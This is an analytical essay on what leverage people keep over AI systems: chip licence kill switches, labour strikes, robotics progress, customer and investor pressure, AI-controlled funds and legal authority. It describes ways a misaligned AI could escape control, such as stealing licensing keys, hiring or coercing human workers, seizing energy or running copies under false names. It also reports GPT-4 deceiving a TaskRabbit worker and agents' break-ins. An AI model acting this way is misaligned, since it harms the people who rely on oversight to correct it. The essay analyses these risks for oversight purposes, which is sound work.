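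Researchers have proposed a usage limit that would stop chips from working unless they regularly received a new licence, signed with the issuer's secret digital key. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on evenly spread dates, an issuer that refused to renew them would stop half of the chips within 15 days and the rest within 30. Without licences, if 9% of chips failed each year, about half would still be running after seven years. The issuer could also stop particular chips without cutting power to everyone else in the building.

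Most chips already in use would lack such controls. But if the world's computing capacity tripled each year and all new chips had them, chips with controls would provide two thirds of capacity after one year and 89% after two. Fast growth makes an embargo damaging, but it would also make a new rule effective quickly.

Nvidia opposes built-in off switches, and argued in August 2025 that they would give hackers and hostile states a way to attack essential computers and would damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had summoned the company the month before over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip. If buyers switched to chips without such controls, the controls would cover less of the world's computing power. A chip's owner can also take it apart and try to disable the off switch.

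An AI agent that stole the licensing key could renew its own licences or refuse everyone else's. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July are a reason to take that risk seriously. Dividing the authority among several issuers who keep their keys offline would help. With five issuers and three signatures required for each renewal, a thief would have to steal three keys to keep the chips running, and any three issuers could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

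## Withholding human work while robots are immature

People do work that AI systems depend on every day, such as running power stations and repairing cables. Stopping that work could hurt the AI side sooner than a chip embargo, which takes months to have an effect. How much people could gain by stopping depends on the value of the output that would be lost, which can be far more than their wages.

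### What is lost when work stops

The elasticity of substitution is a number that says how easily one input, such as machines, can replace another, such as human work. Suppose an economy uses one unit of machines, K, and one unit of labour, L, to produce one unit of output, and labour earns 10% of the income. If the elasticity is a constant σ, output is

Y = (0.9K^r + 0.1L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

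With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.9/K + 0.1/L). As labour shrinks towards zero, 0.1/L grows without limit, so output falls to zero. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and machines alone produce 0.9² = 0.81, so output falls by only 19%. Workers earn the same 10% of output in both economies until they stop working.

| Share of work withdrawn | Output lost if the elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
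|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| 90% | 47% | 21% | 13% |
| 99% | 91% | 37% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% |

When half the work stops, the losses hardly depend on the elasticity. A partial strike would therefore reveal little about whether people are essential.

Suppose the AI side owns all the machines and people bargain as one group over an output of 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, neither side can produce anything alone, so an even split of the surplus gives people 50, five times what they earned in the market. With an elasticity of 2, the machines alone produce 81 and people alone produce 1, so people get (100 + 1 − 81)/2 = 10, the same as they earned in the market.

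*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is low enough to make labour essential. But that estimate describes past economies, and the elasticity can change. In the paper's model, one task cannot make up for the lack of another, but machines can completely replace people within any one task. A firm automates a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply, so a strike that raises wages makes automation happen sooner. People are therefore harder to replace within a month than within ten years.

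### Whether people stay essential

A worker's tasks can remain essential even when machines do nearly everything else. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe an economy that is only as productive as its weakest links. Automation gives machines more tasks, which raises the share of income that goes to their owners. But as machines become plentiful, the things they make get cheaper, which lowers that share again. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of machine income to labour income is

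(b/(1 − b))² × L/K,

where b is the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do 90% of the tasks and there are 162 units of machines for each unit of labour, the ratio is 81/162, so workers still earn two thirds of all income. In one of the chapter's simulations, the machines' share settles at about a third even as automation approaches 100%.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that AI can eventually do every kind of work and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when that work expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, supplementary because growth can continue without more of it.

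Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If some of it still required people, the fixed number of people would limit total output, and automating that work would become more and more valuable. Once machines can do all of it, total output is roughly what the computers produce plus what people add. A strike then removes only what people add, which becomes a tiny share of the total.

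Restrepo's figures also suggest how far away that is. He cites estimates that a human brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, or at least 8 × 10^25 for 8 billion people. The AI chips running at the end of 2025, equal to about 16 million H100s, could do roughly 1.6 × 10^22. If that capacity tripled every year, it would match all human brains in about 8 to 12 years. The comparison is very rough because nobody knows how much computing power a given job requires, and physical work also takes robots and energy.

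Whether people remain necessary depends largely on whether any physical job is impossible to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds essential physical tasks to Restrepo's model. If computing power has a ceiling, people can remain necessary just because those tasks are too expensive to automate. If it has no ceiling, people are sure to remain necessary only if at least one of the tasks is impossible to automate at any price.

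### What strikes have won

On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work at American ports from Maine to Texas. At their top basic wage of $39 an hour, a day's pay for all of them came to about $14 million. JPMorgan estimated that the strike could cost the economy up to $5 billion a day. Much of the trade would only have been delayed, but even a tenth of that estimate is about 35 times the wages. Employers raised their offer from a pay increase of nearly 50% over six years to one of 62%, and the strike ended on its third day.

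The dockworkers and their employers put off the question of automation and settled it in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun. The contract bars fully automated equipment until 2030. Employers may add semi-automated cranes, but reportedly have to create at least one job for each. The technology for full automation already exists, and terminals in Rotterdam and Qingdao run with very few people on the docks. American dockworkers were able to keep it out for six more years because their employers hadn't yet installed it and still needed their labor. They will have to bargain again in 2030, when the machines will probably be better.

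Doing essential work doesn't protect people if someone else can take over. Planes can't fly safely without air traffic controllers, but when about 13,000 American controllers went on strike in August 1981, in violation of federal law, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had refused to strike kept most flights going.

Strikes by people who do cognitive work tend to hurt employers more slowly. The 2023 strike by Hollywood's screenwriters lasted 148 days because studios could rely for months on finished scripts and old programmes. The writers did win an agreement that studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work and must tell writers when material they are given came from AI.

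A small group can have a lot of leverage if it controls a weak link. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link of a chain can be very costly. His example is criminals who use AI to attack the financial system, but the same reasoning applies to a few hundred people who can stop a power station.

All of these employers were losing money or public support. A misaligned AI would give in only if a strike set back its goals, so the useful comparison is with a strike by the people who keep AI systems running and improving.

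### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies are automating their own research faster than almost any other work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure. People still supervise the work, and the figure doesn't show how much of it would continue if they stopped.

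The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

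Ajeya Cotra proposes a more direct measure in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much output an industry would lose if nobody worked in it. In farming, the answer has always been 100%, because tractors don't plant and harvest by themselves. She calls AI "adequate" in an industry once the loss is less than 100%, even if the machines alone would produce very little. AI reaches "parity" when losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

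Cotra thinks AI research hasn't quite reached adequacy. She expects that if people stopped doing it today, the agents would get badly stuck and progress would halt within weeks, though she isn't certain. She expects adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. Companies are unlikely to notice when they reach adequacy, since none would send all its researchers home to test this. A strike could reveal it, but by then the researchers would have lost some of their leverage.

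In several economic models, even a few tasks that only people can do could hold back AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these tasks from those AI can do, and assumes that neither kind can easily replace the other. Better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that need people. Only the second effect reduces researchers' leverage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that if agents can help with only part of the process, extra computing power becomes less and less useful without more human researchers.

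Researchers could lose their leverage while the people who control chips keep theirs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily cognitive work can replace the computing power used for research. Its main model suggests that substitution is easy. When the model accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, meaning that more researchers of any kind would achieve little without more chips. The data are too limited to decide between the two results.

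People might also stay necessary because somebody has to check agents' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion and argues that agents working without enough human oversight would produce things that look valuable but aren't. People would still have to decide what agents should do, verify their work and accept liability for it. This gives people leverage over a company that has to sell reliable work, but much less over a model with its own goals, which wouldn't need anyone to confirm that its work served human purposes.

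A strike by AI researchers today would probably delay future models without affecting those already running. People would have to withhold physical work to stop those models or make the systems they run on decay.

### The physical work behind AI

In an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra lists some of the work an AI population would have to do for itself if there were no people. To avoid shutting down, it would have to maintain the buildings and the power supply. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them, and build data centres and power stations. A strike would hurt much sooner in some of these jobs than in others. The times below are rough.

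| Work | What stops without it | When the AI side would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Running power stations and pipelines | Electricity | Within hours or days |
| Repairing power lines | Supply to damaged areas | After the next storm or serious fault |
| Replacing parts in data centres | Servers and cooling that have failed | Gradually, over weeks or months |
| Mining and refining | Materials for chips, cables and transformers | When stocks run out |
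| Construction | New power stations, fabs and data centres | At once for growth, but not at running sites |

Power station workers could put pressure on the AI side fastest by refusing to work, but the public would lose electricity too. Construction workers who refused to work would do the public less immediate harm and could still slow the AI side's growth, much as a chip embargo could.

### What robots can do in 2026

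Humanoid robots would be a general replacement for these workers because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. Manufacturers shipped 13,317 humanoids in 2025, 87% of them from Chinese companies (International Business Times, *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*, 2026). Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026). However, Sellers (2026) says in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most are still in laboratories and showrooms.

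The best-known factory trial was small. International Business Times reports that robots from the American company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. They worked 1,250 hours over 11 months, fewer hours than one full-time employee would, and loaded about one part every 50 seconds.

A newer trial ran longer without a break. According to Dünya's *İnsansı robotlarda yeni dönem başlıyor! 2027'de fabrikalara toplu giriş yapacaklar* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer Agibot had eight robots work around the clock for six days in June at a factory that makes tablet computers. The company claims that they loaded and moved products to within a millimetre and separated faulty tablets from good ones without a mistake. However, the robots handled the same few objects in the same places, whereas someone repairing a power line after a storm has to deal with whatever has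 broken.

Robots have particular trouble using their hands. Lee, who debated Cotra in Asterisk, says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. Clara Collier, who interviewed them for the magazine, brings up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that today's sensors can't even record the touch signals a robot would need to learn from. Robots might get around this with other sensors, as driverless cars supplement their cameras with radar. Figure says its newest robot's fingertips can detect a force of three grams, but a robot also has to learn what to do with that information.

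Robots are already cheap to buy. The Chinese company Unitree sells one for $13,500, and the home robot NEO, from the Norwegian company 1X, costs $20,000. A $20,000 robot that worked 40 hours a week for two years would cost about $5 an hour before electricity and repairs. If it needed a $1,000 repair every week, it would cost about $30 an hour, more than many human workers cost. Battery life is also a limit. NEO and Boston Dynamics' Atlas both run for about four hours on a charge.

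Production is growing quickly enough that the number of robots may not be the limit for long. Agibot alone aims to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots this year. If total shipments in 2026 come to about 50,000, roughly four times the 2025 total, and then double every year, manufacturers will have built 100 million robots by 2036. If shipments keep quadrupling, they will reach that total in 2032. But these totals count every robot built, including any that have stopped working or can't do a useful job.

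### When AI might no longer need people

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems with the machines, power and factories to keep running and copying themselves even if every human were gone. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee's median forecast is 50 years. He puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that one never exists at 10% or 20%.

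Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about why robots aren't more useful. Cotra suspects that poor AI holds robots back more than poor hardware does. If so, better AI could quickly make existing hardware useful. Companies are already training robots by having them copy people and learn from trial and error. Cotra also allows that very capable AI systems might invent tiny self-copying machines and need few robots. Lee's experience with today's robots would then be a poor guide, but there is little evidence to estimate how likely this is.

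Lee expects slower progress because he has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years ago he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company, Starship, has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Driverless taxis also took years to go from handling 99% of situations to nearly all of them. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot as good as a person, Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to produce the hundred million or billion the world would need.

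He also thinks companies will often prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper than one that walks, if someone can bring it the parts. Automation could then advance rapidly without making people unnecessary. The remaining workers would have a lot of leverage, because they could stop the machine by withholding as little as 1% of the work.

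People could keep some of this leverage by choosing not to automate certain jobs. Cotra notes that AI systems might be capable of maintaining power stations but still fail to keep the grid going if people had never let them do it. She expects such choices to delay automation at AI companies and their suppliers by at most a couple of years, because automation would make them faster and cheaper. The American dockworkers won a six-year ban, but their employers were not racing to build the most capable AI.

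Until AI is self-sufficient, an AI that killed or disabled everyone would destroy itself as well. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a careful AI wouldn't take that risk without first testing whether it could run its own supply chain. An AI practising chip manufacture would probably be easier to notice than one lying about its goals. A reader objected that the argument lists obstacles without seriously considering how an AI would try to get around them, and the most obvious way is to have people do the work.

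### AI systems that direct or hire people

AI agents could do without skilled workers long before they could do without human workers altogether. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear head cameras and follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people would refuse to live that way. If anyone could do an electrician's repairs by following instructions, the electrician's training would matter much less, and strikers would be much easier to replace.

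They disagree about how many people the AI side would then need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the work robots can't do would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile has one job that its robots can't do, someone has to be in Chile to do it. He gives telephone poles and crawl spaces as other examples of places where people would be needed.

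The number of people AI systems depend on matters because an AI side would need to win over only enough workers, not the whole public. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people. Paying 20 million people $1 million each would cost $20 trillion, but paying 1,000 people the same amount would cost $1 billion. She worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, that many willing or coerced people could keep a hostile AI running. She has called for a yearly study of automation, which could also track this number.

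AI agents have already got people to do things for them. In 2023, researchers testing GPT-4 before its release had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The researchers had set up the task and helped GPT-4 carry it out. When Claude ran Anthropic's office shop, it could email staff at Andon Labs and have them restock the shelves for an hourly fee.

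In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting agents book people for physical errands. A Wired reporter who signed up soon afterwards found that most of the jobs were publicity for AI start-ups, so the site was weak evidence of real demand. But it showed that an agent can hire someone just by posting a job and paying through an account that a person has opened for it.

Markets like this weaken the threat to withhold work, because the agent can hire someone else. Workers may also not know who is hiring them. The TaskRabbit worker asked and got a false answer. A technician who would refuse to repair servers for a misaligned AI might accept the same job from what looks like an ordinary maintenance company.

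### Whether people stay worth employing

An AI that could do every job better than people might still gain by hiring them, because of what trade theory calls comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could repair a server faster than a person, but doing so would tie up computing power that could otherwise produce research worth $500. If the repair would take a person five hours, the AI is better off hiring them at any wage below $100 an hour.

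Salib and Goldstein use this argument to show that trade between people and AI could last. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Any chip it uses to control a maintenance robot can't be used to find primes, so it hires people to look after the servers and perhaps pays them with a vaccine formula. There are infinitely many primes, so it always has a better use for its chips than controlling robots.

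But being worth hiring doesn't give people much leverage. If they refused to do the repair, the AI would do it and give up at most the $500 of research. Restrepo shows that this puts a ceiling on wages, because no employer would pay more for human work than it costs to do the same work with computers. At the second-year earnings Fortune reported, an H100 makes about $4 an hour. If one H100 could do someone's job at the same speed, that person could expect to earn at most about $4 an hour, plus the cost of any robot the job required.

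Restrepo still expects total wages to be at least as high as they were before AI. People could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they did before, so nobody could persuade them to work elsewhere for less. He admits that this holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A separate economy would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid its members for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and other limited resources.

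In other models, wages can fall. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), machines eventually become perfect substitutes for human work, so each new machine has the same effect as another worker looking for a job, and wages fall as machines accumulate. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation, which can lower wages, and investment in machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. If enough tasks remain too complex to automate, wages can rise forever. But if production also needs something whose supply can't grow, such as certain minerals, growth eventually stops and wages can collapse.

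People and AI systems are most likely to compete for energy. People don't need computer chips to survive, so feeding people takes little from an AI that is short of chips. But the average person accounts for about 2.4 kilowatts of energy use, counting everything from heating to transport. At 40% efficiency, that would generate about one kilowatt of electricity, roughly enough to run one H100 chip. If electricity were scarce and the chip's work were worth more than the person's, the person couldn't earn enough to outbid the AI for it.

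Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if an AI is limited mainly by energy. Such an AI would do its own repairs and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply instead of trading for it.

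## Consumer demand and ownership of assets

People can also put pressure on AI companies as customers. Refusing to buy gives them leverage if the seller needs the money and can't sell to someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI need a great deal of money, and most of their revenue comes from businesses.

### Who pays for AI

Anthropic published its accounts before its initial public offering in November 2026, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, collects the figures. OpenAI's figures are unconfirmed. The revenue figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and OpenAI declined to comment. The operating loss and customer numbers come from press reports on an investor presentation, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

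| | Anthropic | OpenAI (unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, July to September | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest revenue at a yearly rate | About $80 billion in October (Sacra's estimate) | About $50 billion in November |
| Paying customers | About 40 million | About 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users |

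The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI's annualized revenue had not risen for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). An earlier figure of about $70 billion came down to $50 billion partly because of an accounting change, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

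A few large buyers matter far more to AI companies than the public does. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and the 40 million smaller ones provided 26%. The five largest accounted for about 25% in the first nine months of 2026, so five companies could take away roughly as much revenue as all the small customers. Blake puts businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue at just over half.

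### How easily buyers can leave

Most of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. The company gets 79% of its revenue from usage charges, and many customers have no long-term contract, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than it earned in that quarter.

Companies often use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work to whichever does it better. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. The finance chief of the technology company Fireblocks said, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" (Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

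Customers get better prices when they can switch providers. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But a customer who moves from Claude to ChatGPT is still paying for AI, so switching hurts one company and leaves AI companies' total income much the same. To reduce that total, buyers would have to use less AI, and so far they have used more. A figure from Sacra implies that existing Anthropic customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier.

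The companies that run the marketplaces where AI is sold also have leverage. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers, which also develop competing models, might favour their own.

Anthropic could survive a complete boycott for about three and a half years if its costs didn't rise. It had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and expected another $105 billion from November's share sales. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, but they are likely to rise steeply, so the money could run out sooner.

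### What boycotts have done

In 2025 some users of the language-learning app Duolingo deleted it after the chief executive said the company would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Daily users still grew 40% in the second quarter from a year earlier, at the bottom of the 40–45% range the company had expected. The chief executive blamed the backlash for growth being at the low end. If he was right, the boycott reduced Duolingo's user growth by a few percentage points.

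In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to stop using ChatGPT. It attracted much more attention in late February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day. Within days, OpenAI added wording about domestic surveillance to its agreement, though employees and journalists, as well as customers, had objected.

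A one-day jump in uninstalls doesn't show how many people stayed away. By November OpenAI reportedly had slightly more paying customers than in the second quarter, so any lasting loss was too small to show up in the total. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. If 1.5 million people quit and 8.5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose about $31 million a year, or 0.06% of its revenue. Consumers seem to influence a company more by embarrassing it, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, than by reducing its revenue.

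### What investors can withhold

OpenAI's revenue reportedly covered less than half of its operating costs in the third quarter, and investors or lenders have to supply the rest. Investors who refused to put in more money could therefore slow OpenAI down sooner than most of its customers could.

Anthropic came close to covering its costs, but it has committed to spending far more. Its purchase commitments and leases total $895 billion. About half of that is due before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year, while its revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. It can cancel some of these contracts, including one with SpaceX from 2027. But it owes Google and Amazon more than $100 billion each whether or not it uses their computers, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These fixed bills mean that losing customers or investors would hurt Anthropic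 more.

Investors have the most leverage before they put money in. In early October, potential buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By November, after a briefing on its finances and a fall in the stock market, some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Shareholders who sell now are paid by other investors, so selling takes no money out of the company, although a low share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise more.

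Shareholders also have little say in how Anthropic uses the money. The seven founders own about 10% of the company but, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally chooses a majority of the directors.

Some investors would also lose sales by withholding investment. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that chipmakers and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, generally without votes. Google and Nvidia are putting in $10 billion each, and Anthropic's growth increases demand for what they sell.

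### When wages no longer pay for demand

Consumers can only threaten to stop buying if they have money to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues from these figures that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they have jobs.

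If AI systems do the work that people are now paid for, households lose most of their income, and firms produce for whoever has the money. This could happen without any AI trying to seize power, because firms that replace their staff with cheaper machines take business from those that don't. AI systems might also choose suppliers and investments, so human preferences would guide less of the remaining spending.

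Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms no longer find it worthwhile to maintain the supply chains people need. Even in relative disempowerment, boycotts would lose most of their force because firms would earn so little from people.

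### Whether owners can take the place of workers

Wages can fall without people as a whole having less to spend. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. If machines do all the work, owners get all 100. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post of rough notes, points out that if AI systems own nothing and earn no wages, all of this income still goes to humans, who can have AI systems invest it for them.

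The post also considers AI systems that do earn wages. Developers could make more copies of them until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of the computing power each copy uses, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its income, but it doesn't help people who own very little. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of household-owned shares. The post accepts that economic power would become concentrated among a few people. Most people would then have little to withhold as workers or customers.

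Owning shares may also be less secure than earning a wage. In the comments on the post, Kulveit objects that property rights and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. He adds that people don't necessarily control income collected in their name. For example, Britain's tax office collects money in the name of the king, who has hardly any say in how it is used. Another commenter notes that a worker who loses their savings can still live on wages, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing.

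A third problem raised in the discussion is that most Americans and Canadians couldn't legally invest in the leading AI companies. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's shares, but private investors had already made most of the gains. The company's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and the November sale, partly because it raised new money. Defenders of the post reply that such limits favour rich people over poor people but don't give AI systems any advantage.

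Taxing AI income could be harder than the post suggests, because an AI could treat its own consumption as a business expense. Suppose an AI-run firm earns 100 and spends 90 on computing power that mainly serves the AI's own aims. It reports a profit of 10, and a 50% tax raises only 5. Companies would also have reason to resist such taxes. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

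### When machines buy from each other

A chipmaker could buy electricity from a power company, which buys AI services from an AI developer, which buys chips from the chipmaker. These firms could trade enormous amounts without selling anything to consumers. If people own all three and receive the profits, they still decide what those profits pay for. Businesses already buy a great deal from one another, so a large volume of such trade is weak evidence that people are losing control.

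The danger is that firms reinvest their profits instead of paying them out. Suppose they have 100 left after covering their running costs, put 90 into more machines and pay their owners 10. People legally own everything but decide how to spend only a tenth of the profits. Growth could continue like this for a long time. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that grows as fast as possible by reinvesting everything beyond what its workers need to live.

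In such an economy, a consumer boycott would free up electricity and materials for building more machines, which might even help the AI side. Shareholders could do more by making firms pay out their profits, but only if they had enough votes. The post's reply therefore works only if people control their assets as well as own them.

### How ownership could shift

AI systems could gain control of assets without any right to own property. People might legally own an investment fund while an AI decided what the fund bought and never paid anything out.

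Suppose AI-controlled funds hold 20% of all assets, earn 8% a year and reinvest all of it. Human owners hold the other 80% and also earn 8%, but spend half of it, so their assets grow at 4%. The funds start with a quarter as much as the human owners. After t years, the ratio of the funds' assets to the humans' is

0.25 × (1.08/1.04)^t.

This ratio reaches 1, meaning that each side holds half, when t = ln 4/ln(1.08/1.04), or about 37 years. The funds catch up because people have to live on some of their returns, not because the funds invest better. Giving every human owner an excellent AI adviser would not prevent this if the funds' returns improved as well. If both sides earned 10% and people still spent half of theirs, the funds would reach half of all assets sooner, in about 30 years.

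| Change to the example | Funds grow by | Human owners' assets grow by | Years until the funds hold half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4% | 37 |
| The funds earn 10% | 10% | 4% | 25 |
| The funds earn 12% | 12% | 4% | 19 |
| 25% tax on everyone's returns | 6% | 3% | 48 |
| 25% tax on the funds' returns only | 6% | 4% | 73 |
| 50% tax on the funds' returns only | 4% | 4% | Never |
| Human owners spend only a quarter of their returns | 8% | 6% | 74 |

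These taxes work better if governments give the money to people who save some of it. If people received the 25% tax on the funds and saved half, the funds would need about 102 years to reach half of all assets, instead of 73.

People might not notice the original 37-year shift, because their assets would more than quadruple in that time. But their spending as a share of all returns would fall from 40% to 25%, which is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This disempowerment could become absolute for some necessities. If the price of energy rose by 5% a year while people's spending rose by 4%, their money would buy about 30% less energy after 37 years.

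The example assumes that AI-controlled funds already hold 20% of assets. If they started with 1%, they would need about 122 years to reach half. Returns are also unlikely to stay constant for that long, since they usually fall as investors run out of good projects. But if the funds' returns rose, a fixed tax rate could become too low to keep their share from growing. A 50% tax holds the funds at a fifth of all assets while they earn 8%. If their returns rose to 12% and human owners' returns didn't rise, the funds would reach half in about 73 years, and the government would have to raise the tax to 67% to hold their share steady.

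## Legal authority over AI agents

To collect a tax on AI-controlled funds, tax officials would have to find the funds and order someone to pay, and a bank or the police would have to act if nobody paid. Most legal powers over AI agents work in similar steps. Lawmakers make a rule, somebody notices a breach, a judge or official issues an order, and a person or machine carries it out.

A legal order can take effect quickly when a known company runs the AI system. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI's staff carried out the order within about a day, so the regulator didn't need access to any servers. An agent running on rented machines under a false name would have no staff to carry out an order, and officials would first have to find out who was hosting it.

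### What the law lets people withhold

AI systems are property, so they have no legal claim to money, contracts or their own survival. People can withhold these things, but an agent may have ways around each refusal:

| What people can withhold | Who has to act | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Courts and registries, by not recognising an AI as an owner | A person or company holds the property for it |
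| Enforceable contracts | Judges, by rejecting an AI's claim | It takes payment in advance, or signs in a company's name |
| Bank accounts | Banks, by refusing or freezing an account | It uses a person's account or cryptocurrency |
| Licences | Licensing bodies | It works under a licensed person's name |
| Access to a market | Regulators, developers and app stores | It serves customers from another country |
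| Protection from deletion | Nobody, since the owner may delete it | Someone else keeps a copy |

Under a uniform act that 49 American states have adopted, two software agents can already form a binding contract between the people or firms that use them, even if no person has read the terms. A firm may also have to honour what its software tells customers. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800.

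If an AI owns nothing, people can threaten it with little except deletion or retraining. If AI systems had property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, courts could impose small penalties for small violations, or bar an AI from certain kinds of business, much as a dishonest lawyer loses a licence. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AI systems broad privacy rights and any right to copy themselves without oversight. An AI could use privacy to hide new abilities, and its copies could soon outnumber people.

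### Laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, and both people and companies have it. The US states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned it for AI systems, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports. A Kentucky lawmaker announced another in September, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

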